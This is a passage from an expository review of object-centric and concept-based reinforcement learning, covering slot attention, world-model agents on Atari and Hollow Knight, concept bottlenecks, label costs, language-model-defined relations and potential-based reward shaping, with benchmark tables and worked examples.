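| Slots | The number of slots | Separates objects less reliably, especially in realistic scenes |

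The researchers also tried SAM, an earlier segmentation model, on the modern game Hollow Knight without giving it any labelled frames. It roughly separated the objects but often drew the boundaries at the wrong scale. Human labels therefore help determine what counts as one object, as well as where it is.

### How slot attention finds objects

Slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no labels. A slot is a list of numbers that can come to describe any object in the image. The user chooses how many slots there are, usually one for each object that could appear and one for the background. The method works like this:

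1. A network turns the image into a list of features for each small region, including the region's position.
2. Each slot starts with random numbers.
3. The network scores how well each region matches each slot.
4. It converts each region's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for the region.
5. Each slot takes an average of the regions' features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network updates the slot with this average.
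6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, typically three times.

If $m_{ik}$ is the score of region $i$ for slot $k$, and $v_i$ stands for the region's features, the share $a_{ik}$ and the average $u_k$ are

$$a_{ik} = \frac{e^{m_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{m_{ij}}}, \qquad u_k = \frac{\sum_i a_{ik}\,v_i}{\sum_i a_{ik}}$$

Suppose there are two slots, and a region scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second. Its shares are then 0.88 and 0.12, so it influences the first slot much more. That slot becomes more like the region and will probably match it even better in the next round. Regions with similar features tend to end up in the same slot.

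The network learns all this by redrawing the image from the slots. In a version by Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a decoder turns each slot into a picture $\hat o^k$ and a mask $M^k$, which sets how much that picture contributes to each pixel. A separate picture $\hat o_{BG}$ holds the unchanging background:

$$\hat o = \sum_k M^k \odot \hat o^k + M_{BG} \odot \hat o_{BG}$$

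The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the masks add up to 1 at every pixel. Training reduces the difference between $\hat o$ and the real image.

This loss has no term for objects. Slots often come to represent single objects because a short list of numbers can describe one object more easily than several unrelated ones, but a slot can also represent half an object or two objects. As in ordinary reconstruction, a one-pixel ball contributes very little to the loss. The slots have no fixed order, so the slot that represents the ball in one frame might represent a paddle in the next. Some agents reduce this problem by starting each frame's slots from those of the previous frame.

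### A world model with six labelled frames per game

OC-STORM (Zhang et al., 2025) adds information about objects to STORM, the world-model agent that did badly in the Pong simulator test. A person outlines two to four objects in six frames of each Atari game, or 156 frames for all 26 games. Cutie follows these objects through the game and summarises each one in 2,048 numbers. The world model receives these summaries and a small image of the whole screen, and learns to predict both. If Cutie loses track of an object, the program replaces that object's summary with zeros.

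The researchers compared several versions on the Atari 100k test, with five training runs per game. The percentages are human-normalised.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 106.6% | 33.2% |
| DreamerV3 with Cutie's summaries | 119.4% | 42.6% |
| STORM | 114.2% | 42.5% |
| STORM with Cutie's outlines as images | 107.2% | 35.5% |
| STORM with SAM2's summaries | 124.6% | 35.0% |
| STORM with Cutie's summaries (OC-STORM) | 134.8% | 43.8% |

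OC-STORM scored higher than STORM in 18 games and lower in seven, and both scored zero in Freeway. The median hardly changed, and more than half of the rise in the mean comes from Krull, where the score rose from 6,522 to 9,715.

In half of the 26 games, SAM2 or Cutie could consistently find every object that matters for decisions. The mean in these games rose from 147.7% to 186.2%, while the mean in the other half rose from 80.8% to 83.4%. Without Krull, the gain in the first group would be about 17 percentage points, still much larger than in the other half. So objects seem to help mainly when the agent can reliably find them.

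SAM2 does better than Cutie on standard segmentation tests but was less useful to the agent. The researchers suggest that SAM2's summaries, which it uses to classify objects, lose information about where the objects are. They attribute the poor result with outlines to noise and to the low resolution of the images, which removes important detail from small objects.

Other experiments on Boxing, Pong and Breakout gave the agent only the object summaries, without the image:

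- Scores fell as the researchers randomly hid more of the summaries, but the agent could still learn with some of them missing.
- Labelling more frames made results more reliable, even in Boxing and Pong, where a single frame shows everything. Cutie could lose a boxer who was throwing a punch if the labelled frames showed him standing.
- Leaving out the object that the player controls caused a large drop.
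- Adding the brick wall in Breakout could make the agent worse, probably because Cutie treated the wall as one object and hardly registered missing bricks.

Object information helped more consistently in Hollow Knight, where STORM's world model reproduced the scenery but left out the player and the enemy. After about three hours of play per opponent, OC-STORM won 100% of fights against one opponent, compared with STORM's 67%, and 48% against another, compared with STORM's 5%. Both lost every fight against the hardest opponent. Against God Tamer, OC-STORM scored more hits but won less often than STORM (55% versus 70%). Each win rate comes from three training runs.

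Atari agents can also do well without human labels. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, two world-model agents without object lists, DIAMOND (145.9%) and Δ-IRIS (138.3%), have higher means than OC-STORM. DyMoDreamer, by Boxuan Zhang and colleagues, gets much of the same information by comparing successive frames. It marks the pixels that changed, widens the marked areas slightly and gives the model a second image showing only those areas. Its mean of 156.6% suggests that on simple screens, information about what moved may be nearly as useful as information about what the objects are.

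### Recent agents with unlabelled objects

Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent, STICA, learns its slots while it learns to act. In eight tasks that require moving through a simulated room from a first-person view, its average return was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3. In one of the simpler tasks, its return was clearly lower than DreamerV3's, at 13.6 compared with 19.1. In a task where the agent has to push an object to a goal, STICA succeeded 33% of the time and DreamerV3 16%.

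STICA also estimates how relevant each slot is to the decision and scales its attention to that slot accordingly. If ordinary attention would treat two objects equally, and their relevance scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets nine times as much attention as the second after scaling. The researchers call this "causality-aware", meaning only that the decision depends on some objects more than others, since the agent doesn't test what causes what.

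Nishimoto and Matsubara tested which parts of the design mattered by removing components in two tasks. Replacing an ordinary world model with an object-based one improved results only marginally. A policy designed to work with separate objects helped noticeably, and the relevance scores helped a lot. So most of the improvement came from how the agent used the objects.

Tree search has produced similarly modest gains. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built ObjectZero by giving EfficientZero V2 pretrained slots and a network that models how each pair of objects interacts. ObjectZero beat other object-based agents on two robot tasks but did only about as well as EfficientZero V2. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 with five slots to 190 with twenty.

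Their next agent, COMET, combines tree search with STICA's relevance scores and attaches the chosen action separately to each object. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) report in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* that COMET's average score over eight tasks was higher than its rivals' early in training. This is evidence that it learns faster, but not necessarily that it performs better in the end. The researchers warn against reading the relevance scores as measurements of cause and effect.

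Several of these tests come from *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 study by Jaesik Yoon and colleagues that combined pretrained slots with the PPO algorithm. In the ObjectZero experiments, an agent of this design used the same slots as ObjectZero but did worse than EfficientZero V2 on both tasks, so good slots evidently don't make up for a less efficient learning algorithm.

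*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result. Its model learns a position, size and appearance for each object without labels. The model redrew scenes about as well as DreamerV3 or better, including scenes with new combinations of shape and colour. But a robot arm trained on these descriptions learned to reach a block and then had trouble grasping and lifting it, and its final performance was worse than DreamerV3's.

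To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the block. The block's description began to change up to ten frames before contact. A block's size shouldn't depend on how close the arm is, so the policy was receiving unreliable information just when the task required precision. The researchers suspect that this explains the failure, but they haven't tested a remedy, and they ran each version only twice.

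### What does not fit on the list

Some things that matter in a game are not objects. In Gopher, the gopher digs tunnels to reach the player's carrots, and a tunnel is a space with no fixed shape. Zhang and colleagues labelled only two objects in this game, and OC-STORM scored 4,457 while plain STORM scored 5,307. They say their summaries are also poorly suited to walls and passages, so the agent still needs the image. Diuk and colleagues could treat walls as objects because Taxi's grid divides them into 26 equal pieces.

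Identical objects cause trouble too. In a Hollow Knight fight with several similar enemies, Cutie sometimes lost track of one of them.

Much of the success of object-based agents therefore depends on an almost error-free list of objects, which a simulator can provide but a camera usually can't. Even with such a list, the agent has to learn which relations matter. Double DQN was slow to learn this in Botos and colleagues' study, and Delfosse and colleagues' decision tree followed the wrong paddle.

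## Making the agent decide through named concepts

An ordinary network learns which relations between objects matter in a form that people can't read. A concept bottleneck makes this step readable by splitting the agent in two. One part, $g$, turns the image $s$ into values for a fixed set of named concepts. The other part, $f$, chooses an action from those values alone:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

No other information reaches $f$, so it treats two screens with the same concept values identically. This makes the agent's mistakes easier to trace. In DoorKey, a small grid game, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk through it to a goal. If it reaches an open door and turns away, a person can check the value of the concept "door open". If that value is wrong, the fault lies in $g$, and if all the values are right, it lies in $f$. The person can also correct the value and see whether the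 agent now goes through.

Researchers introduced this design in 2020 for classifying images, where a concept might be the colour of a bird's wing. In reinforcement learning, the usual method trains both parts together and adds a penalty for wrong concepts to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

The second term requires correct concept values for the images, so somebody has to provide them.

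### From objects to a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues built the agents whose decision tree exposed the shortcut in Pong. They call them SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents, because information passes through several readable stages:

1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, present and previous position, and colour.
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects along each axis or the speed of one object.
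3. A small network with two layers of 64 units learns with PPO to choose actions from these numbers.
4. A standard algorithm trains a decision tree to copy the network.

A person can then follow any decision down the tree. In one Skiing position, the agent steered right because it was more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

The tree needs the relations more than the network does. A network can subtract the paddle's height from the ball's by itself, but each test in the tree uses a single number. With the difference as an input, the tree can check whether the ball is above the paddle in one step. With only the two heights, it needs a long series of tests to approximate the answer. When the researchers removed the relations, the networks did clearly worse in one of nine games and the trees in six.

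The main comparison used nine Atari games, with 20 million frames of training and three training runs per agent. In the guided version, the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Random play | Human | Pixel-based PPO | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 160.7 | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
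| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 20,182 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The SCoBots clearly match the pixel-based agents here, but those agents were unusually weak. These tests used a newer version of the Atari software, which repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. On an older version, which also differed in other settings, the same kind of pixel-based agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix, far more than any SCoBot in the table. The researchers give no SCoBot scores for that version.

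The guided agent's Tennis score is also suspicious. It is exactly 0.0 with no variation between runs, which is what an agent would score if it never served.

The SCoBots also did not have to learn to detect objects in images, because OCAtari read the objects from the console's memory. To imitate a real detector's errors, the researchers hid 5% of the objects at random and shifted the positions of the others by a few pixels. The network version still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. This suggests that the agent can still learn when the object list has moderate errors, but not that it could learn to produce the list from images.

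### Correcting the agent

In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects without hurting performance, and the guided agent scored 17.5. It won points with steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach. A second fix kept the opponent in the list but added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either. The extra reward also helped early in training, when a beginner agent needed about 820 steps per winning shot instead of about 2,230.

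In Kangaroo, the unguided agent punched monkeys instead of climbing to the joey, so the researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey. Their code rewards moving left on some platforms and right on others, with a smaller reward for moving up, so it describes the route as well as the goal. The guided agent completed the level, while the unguided SCoBots and the pixel-based agents did not.

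In Skiing, the player must steer between pairs of flags. The game subtracts points for every moment that passes but counts missed flags only at the end of the run. Neither the unguided SCoBots nor the pixel-based agents learned to connect the final score to the flags, and both did worse than random play. When the researchers added a reward for being close to the next two flags, the agent skied to the gap between them and stopped, since it could collect the reward there at every step. They then rewarded speed as well, and the agent reached 83% of the human level.

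These repairs corrected different kinds of error. In Pong, the reward was right but the agent based its decisions on the wrong object, so removing the misleading concept was enough. In Kangaroo, the agent had good reason to attend to the monkeys because punching them earned points. Removing monkeys from its list of concepts would not have made rescuing the joey worth more. In Skiing, the game rewarded passing the flags, but too late for the agent to learn from it.

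A program that can read the objects' positions can compute a reward for progress towards the joey or the flags, even for a pixel-based agent with no concept bottleneck. Delfosse and colleagues didn't test a pixel-based agent with these rewards, so their results in Kangaroo and Skiing don't show that the bottleneck caused the improvement. The bottleneck did make the faults easier to find, and it supplied ready-made quantities for writing the new rewards.

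### The cost of labels

Outside a game whose memory we can read, someone has to label the concepts. An earlier method needed labels for every screen the agent saw during training, which amounted to between 1 and 15 million screens in the games tested by Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*. Their own method reduces this number by choosing the screens carefully:

1. The agent plays with its current policy, and a program keeps a random sample of the screens, because neighbouring screens are nearly identical.
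2. Several concept networks, trained on the labels so far, predict the concepts on each screen. The screens on which they disagree most go to the annotator.
3. The agent's own concept network, $g$, trains on all the labels.
4. With $g$ frozen, PPO trains $f$, and the process starts again with the improved policy.

For concepts with separate categories, disagreement is 1 minus the share of networks that give the most common answer. If three out of five networks predict that a door is open, the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and if all five agree, it is 0. Repeating the labeling matters because an untrained agent rarely gets far, so if it used all its labels at the start, it might never see later stages. In a version of CartPole, where the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, a single round gave 53% of the maximum reward, while the full method gave 100%.

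With exact labels, the method came close to the maximum in all five games, where the maximum is the score of an agent that receives the true concepts. The table shows how many screens needed labels and how well the method did when GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, provided the labels.

| Game | Labelled screens | Concepts per screen | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 500 | 4 | below 25% of maximum |
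| DoorKey | 300 | 12 | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 11 | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 8 | below 25% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 7 | below 25% |

Labelling a screen takes more work than giving a single answer. DoorKey required 3,600 values, for 12 concepts on each of 300 screens, and Pong required 35,000. The study took exact labels from the games' source code or memory, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the labels come from people who get tired and make mistakes.

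GPT-4o gave wrong values for 13% of the concepts in DynamicObstacles and 30% in DoorKey. The error rate was over 80% in Boxing and Pong, where it had to choose positions from 100 or more possible values. Some Pong concepts also required comparing several frames. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so we can infer little about newer models from these figures.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether correcting concepts helps a trained agent. They corrupted the concept values (in most games, by changing each one with a probability of 20%), then restored the true values one concept at a time. The agent's reward rose as they restored more values. In DoorKey, changing only the value for whether the door was open changed the agent's action.

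### Using unreliable concepts as hints

A less demanding approach is to train the agent on a model's guesses without making it depend on them. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated robot arm with a camera on its wrist. Given a task such as opening a microwave, a language model names the object that matters, here the door handle. A second model outlines that object in the camera images.

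The agent has to redraw the outline from its own features. The error trains those features and serves as a bonus reward, so the agent seeks out views of the object that it can't yet outline. The decision layers receive the learned features and not just the named object, so this is not a strict bottleneck. But a wrong outline doesn't directly cause a wrong action, and the trained robot no longer needs the models that produced the outlines.

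The full method had an average success rate of 88% over five tasks, which fell to 44% without the bonus reward. The trained policy also lifted an object with a real robot arm in 8 out of 10 attempts, without further training.

The outlines were often poor. Mao and colleagues measured their quality by dividing the area shared by the outline and the true object by the area that either covered. The result was 0.91 for the lifting task but 0.007 for turning a knob, where the model hardly ever found the right object. Their agent still beat the alternatives on the knob task. This advantage is very unlikely to have come from knowing where the knob was, unless the outlines were better during training, when the program tracked them from frame to frame.

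The researchers also report success rates of at least 70% with artificial outlines in which 25% of the pixels were correct. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if a program flips pixels at random, an outline that is 25% correct is the negative of one that is 75% correct, so it contains just as much information about the object.

### Which concepts does a decision need?

Fewer concepts mean less labelling and a shorter explanation, but the agent may then confuse situations that require different actions. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this trade-off into a selection method. For any two states, they compare the expected return of every action and take the largest difference:

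$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

A set of concepts has an error $\varepsilon$ equal to the largest $D$ between two states that the concepts can't tell apart. The researchers apply an earlier theorem to show that the best policy based on those concepts falls short of the best possible policy by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One of their examples has four states in a circle. The agent can stay or move one step either way, and it gets 1 point for each step that it starts in state 1 or 3. If the agent decides using the concept "even number", it can stay on odd numbers and move on even ones. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, its average return is then 9.5, the highest possible. With the concept "divisible by 3", it has to treat states 1, 2 and 4 alike. Its best option is to keep moving until it reaches state 3, even when it starts in state 1, where staying would be better. Its average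 return falls to about 9.1.

The example also shows how loose the guarantee is. With "divisible by 3", $\varepsilon$ is 1.9, so the bound on the loss is 380, but the actual loss is at most 0.9. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding which concepts to keep than for predicting how well the agent will do.

The selection method collects states from an agent's play and solves an optimisation problem to find the $k$ concepts that leave the fewest important differences undetected. The researchers tested it in five environments, including a simulator of blood sugar in diabetes, and limited the selection to a quarter of the available concepts in each. With exact concept values, the method did best in four of the five environments. It beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole and by 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong.

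The method reduces the work of choosing concepts, but people still had to write the list of candidates, which had 228 entries for Pong.

### Why "left" can come to mean "right"

Even if labels are expensive, reward alone can't replace them, because it doesn't determine which concept each output represents. Suppose $g$ has two outputs, named "left of the ladder" and "right of the ladder", and the agent has learned to go right when the first is high and left when the second is high. If we swap both the outputs and the agent's responses to them, the output named "left of the ladder" is high when the player is on the right, and the agent goes left when it is high. The agent still behaves the same way on every screen and earns the same reward, even though the names are now wrong. With five interchangeable concepts, there are 120 ways to assign the names.

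*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in agents that follow logical rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each relation, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for how true the relation is. If the network swapped left and right, the rule would send the player away from the ladder, and training on reward could correct this. But reward is rare, and it only corrects errors that affect the player's success.

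The right meaning of "left of" also depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to react before reaching the flags, so "left of the flag" should apply to positions above it.

The researchers therefore ask a language model to write a general definition of each relation as a short program. They compare it with the learned relation at 49 × 49 = 2,401 positions. If the definition gives $\hat v_i$ at position $i$ and the learned relation gives $v_i$, the alignment loss for one relation is

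$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{2401}\sum_i \left[\hat v_i \ln v_i + (1-\hat v_i)\ln(1-v_i)\right]$$

Suppose the definition gives "left" a value of 0.9 at some position. If the learned relation also gives 0.9, that position contributes 0.33 to the average. If the names are swapped and the relation gives 0.1, the position contributes 2.08. Training therefore favours the version with the right names.

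The weight of this loss can shrink during training as $c\,(1-\kappa t/T)$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the last one. With $c = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the weight is 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. The agent is therefore guided by the general definition early on and adapts it to the game through experience.

The agent can't tell whether a rule is useful until it knows what the rule's relations mean, but it learns their meaning only through the rules. To avoid this circular problem, the researchers first train the relations while keeping the rules fixed, in versions of the games that have no enemies and reward only the main goals. The table shows the scores in two of these simplified games.

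| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based PPO | 1,045 | 453 |
| Rules with relations written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Rules with GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Rules with Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Rules with learned relations, no alignment loss | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude's definitions | 3,625 | 981 |

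In Kangaroo, the agent nearly matched the experts when it used both the definitions and learning from reward, but neither was enough alone. In Seaquest, the agent did almost as well without the alignment loss, so a good score there is no evidence that the relations mean what their names suggest.

In the full games, the rules and a pixel-based network control the agent together, and the learned relations stay fixed. GRAIL with Claude's definitions earned the highest score in Kangaroo, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with expert-written relations. In Seaquest, the agent with expert-written relations scored 4,706 but never rescued all six divers, while the GPT-4o version of GRAIL did so 1.05 times per game. Named concepts therefore did not remove the conflict between scoring points and reaching the game's goal, even though these agents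 received an extra reward for completing a level.

GRAIL needs no labelled screens, but it still relies on a set of relations fixed in advance, rules written by a language model, and objects provided by OCAtari.

### Stating a preference in words

Named concepts can also help people say what they want. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) describes PRESCA, a system in which a user names something the agent should avoid. The paper's example is a simplified version of Minecraft, where an agent has to deliver a ladder. It can build one from a plank, or it can enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area.

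We couldn't tell from the user's choices between clips alone whether they object to the storage area or to repaired ladders, because the two always occur together. Letting the user name the storage area removes this ambiguity. If the system doesn't know the concept yet, it has to learn a classifier for it from the user's yes-or-no answers about individual screens.

If the system chose screens at random for these questions, and the agent was in the storage area on 1% of them, the user would have to judge about 100 screens to find one positive example. So the system also asks how the new concept relates to one it already knows. The agent can get a broken ladder only in the storage area, so a screen from just before it first holds one is very likely to be a positive example. The system looks for more examples among screens close in time, since the agent usually needs several steps to leave.

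Once the classifier works, the system trains the agent to avoid the storage area and adds the concept to its vocabulary, so the next user with the same preference doesn't have to teach it again. The agent can still choose its actions from images, because only the preference has to be expressed using a named concept.

The ambiguity could return in the classifier, though. If nearly all the positive examples come from around the broken ladder, it might learn "near the broken ladder" instead of "in the storage area". The user's answers would need to cover other parts of the area and empty-handed visits to it. Soni and colleagues limit their system to avoiding a named situation and leave more complicated preferences as an extension.

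### Missing, misleading and badly chosen concepts

A strict bottleneck can't make up for a concept that nobody included. In Raman and colleagues' version of CartPole, which has 12 yes-or-no concepts to choose from, an agent with only two never scored above 38 out of 100. Concepts that were only 85% accurate also limited the score to 43. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the agent reached 77. SCoBots have a similar gap in Ms. Pac-Man, because their concepts describe objects but not the layout of the maze.

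We can let extra information bypass the concepts, but then the concepts no longer fully explain the decision. This happens with GRAIL in the full games. If the pixel-based network has a weight of 0.7 at some moment, it contributes 70% of each action's probability, and the readable rules contribute only 30%.

A named unit may also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose $g$ and $f$ train together, and "door open" takes values between 0 and 1. A reader would take both 0.8 and 0.9 to mean that the door is open, but $f$ could use the difference as a code for something else, such as whether the key is near. Training on reward would reinforce this if it helped the agent play. Reward can't create such a code if $g$ is frozen while $f$ trains, as in the work of Ye and colleagues, or if relations are computed by fixed formulas, as in SCoBots.

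Shindo and colleagues found something close to this in their own agents. In some training runs in Kangaroo, the relation "left of the ladder" responded to a ladder on a different platform. The ladders don't move, so the agent can work out its position from any of them, and the error need not lower its score. The relation "on the ladder" responded more strongly to the top platform, even when it was meant to describe a ladder lower down. The researchers suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this. If so, the unit had come to represent progress as well as position. Such errors mostly appeared when they gave the alignment loss too little weight.

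An agent can use one concept in place of another even when the concept it uses means exactly what its name suggests. In Pong, the SCoBot had the correct height of the opponent's paddle and used it instead of the ball's height.

The person who chooses the concepts can be wrong too. In Boxing, Delfosse and colleagues' guidance lowered the agent's score from 97.1 to 69.0. They had removed the boxers' previous positions, among other information, so the agent couldn't tell which way its opponent was moving. This probably explains at least part of the drop. They made a similar mistake with their first reward in Skiing, which taught the agent to stop between the flags.

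Automatic selection might have avoided the mistake in Boxing, but it can't account for what the designers of Kangaroo wanted. By Raman and colleagues' definition, a concept matters only if it separates states with different expected returns. If an agent earns its points by punching monkeys, the distance to the joey may have little effect on its return, so the method could leave out that concept, even though a person who had read the game's description would keep it.

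## Supplying human knowledge as hints, rules, programs and pretrained models

The first reward that Delfosse and colleagues added to Skiing taught their agent to stop between the flags. A theorem from 1999 describes extra rewards that can't backfire in this way. To create them, a person only has to give each situation a rough score for how promising it looks, and the agent learns everything else itself.

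### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds a second reward $F$ to the ordinary one. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that this can't change which policy is best if $F$ has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi(s)$, the potential, is the person's score for state $s$. The agent is paid for moving to a more promising state and charged for moving back. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

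$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends on where the agent started, not on what it did, so the potentials add the same amount to every policy's return and don't change how the policies rank.

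Suppose a player stands at the left end of a corridor, four steps from an exit worth 1 point, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each cell's potential is minus the number of steps left, so the five potentials are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The first step to the right earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and the next three earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. With discounting, these add up to 1.3 + 1.08 + 0.891 + 0.729 = 4. The exit adds 0.729, for a total return of 4.729. A player who stands still forever earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 per step, which also adds up to 4 with discounting, but never gets the exit's 0.729.

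Now suppose the agent gets 1 point for each step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. Walking to the exit returns 4.168 in total. Stepping right and left forever returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy is never to leave the corridor.

Shaping helps because the agent learns immediately that moving right (1.3) is better than standing still (0.4). Without it, the agent learns nothing about the first three steps until the value of the exit has spread back to them. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a speed-up. If the potential rose towards the wrong end, the best policy would still be to leave, but the agent would first have to unlearn the hint.

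The guarantee also means that such rewards cannot correct a task whose best policy is not the behavior people want. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earned more than rescuing the joey, so the researchers' added reward had to change the best policy. A potential-based reward might have drawn the agent up the ladders early in training, but punching monkeys would still have earned more overall.

### Fifty-one people try to help a learner

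To test how well people use such methods, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) recruited 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers for *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*. Their agents kept a table of Q-values instead of training a network and received the state directly, so the study did not involve learning from pixels.

The participants could help in three ways. With an abstraction, they wrote a shorter description of the state, and the agent treated all states with the same description as one. With shaping, they wrote an extra reward. With similarities, they wrote a function $\sigma$ that says how alike two situations are, from 0 to 1. After each step, the agent also corrects its estimates for similar states and actions:

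$$Q(\tilde s,\tilde a) \leftarrow Q(\tilde s,\tilde a) + \alpha\,\sigma(s,a,\tilde s,\tilde a)\,\delta$$

$\delta$ is the error in the original estimate. If $\delta$ is 1.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the estimate for the actual move rises by 0.17, and the estimate for a move with a similarity of 0.5 rises by 0.085. Many students used mirror images, so that what the agent learned in the top half of a football pitch also applied in the bottom half.

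Sixteen students worked on a simple football game, and sixteen worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey on a grid. The football game has about 41,000 combinations of state and action, and Pursuit has about 46 million. Students had at most 45 minutes for each method. The table gives averages, and lower numbers are better in Pursuit.

| Help | Football: games won during training | Football: games won afterwards | Pursuit: steps to catch prey during training | Pursuit: steps afterwards |
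|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 72.5% | 144 | 36 |
| Abstraction | 42.7% | 47.7% | 132 | 55 |
| Similarities | 68.2% | 74.5% | 110 | 33 |
| Shaping | not tested | not tested | 45 | 25 |
| Shaping and similarities | not tested | not tested | 37 | 29 |

In football, where the students' agents already had a simple shaping reward, no abstraction beat the unaided learner after training. In Pursuit, abstraction helped slightly during training but led to worse play in the end, as we would expect if the students had merged states that call for different actions. This may also explain the football result. Merging lets the agent learn from fewer examples, but the agent can't learn to tell merged states apart, however much experience it gets. A similarity of 0.5 still leaves each state its own entry in the table.

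Shaping worked well in Pursuit because the obvious hint was correct. Fourteen of the sixteen students rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey. The other sixteen students worked on a version of Super Mario, where the obvious hint is to move right, but Mario must also avoid enemies and gaps. Of the 48 agents they wrote, 34 did worse than the unaided learner by both measures. Rosenfeld and colleagues blame the time limit, since each test run took up to half a minute.

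Mario is also the exception to the finding that abstraction helps least. Ten of the sixteen abstractions failed, compared with eleven of the shaping functions and thirteen of the similarity functions. These differences are small, and the unaided learner already used a 27-variable description that earlier researchers had designed, so the game was not a clean test of abstraction.

The three experts each worked on one game with no time limit. They beat the unaided learner with every method, but abstraction again came last. Two of them reused abstractions from earlier papers, so we can't conclude that abstraction is hard even for experts. The Mario expert spent about two hours on shaping and found that his functions got worse the more he worked on them, with the best being the first or second he tried.

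Bad hints could do a lot of harm. In Pursuit, the agents that failed by both measures were 4 to 120 times worse than the learner that had no help.

### Suggesting the next move

Besides providing a score, a person can tell the agent what to achieve next. Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Physically Embedded Planning Problems*, using games that standard agents can learn in abstract form. They built the games in a physics simulator, where an agent had to move a robot arm to place a piece in tic-tac-toe or Go, or roll a ball-shaped body into boxes to solve Sokoban.

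They compared three agents. The first received the true state of the puzzle, a target state from a planner that could already play the game, and a bonus whenever it reached the target in time. The second received the same, except that its target was a randomly chosen legal move. The third had no planner. In Sokoban it had only cameras and body sensors, while in the two board games it also received the state of the board.

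The table shows how often the agents solved Sokoban levels after 15 billion steps, or about 24 years of simulated time. In the stricter version, pegs in the floor stop the agent from pushing boxes diagonally, a move the abstract game also forbids.

| Version and level | Expert planner | Random planner | No planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pegs, hardest | 95.0% | 97.7% | 62.9% |
| With pegs, easiest | 100.0% | 75.2% | 99.8% |
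| With pegs, middle | 94.8% | 48.7% | 68.4% |
| With pegs, hardest | 54.6% | 30.2% | 9.4% |

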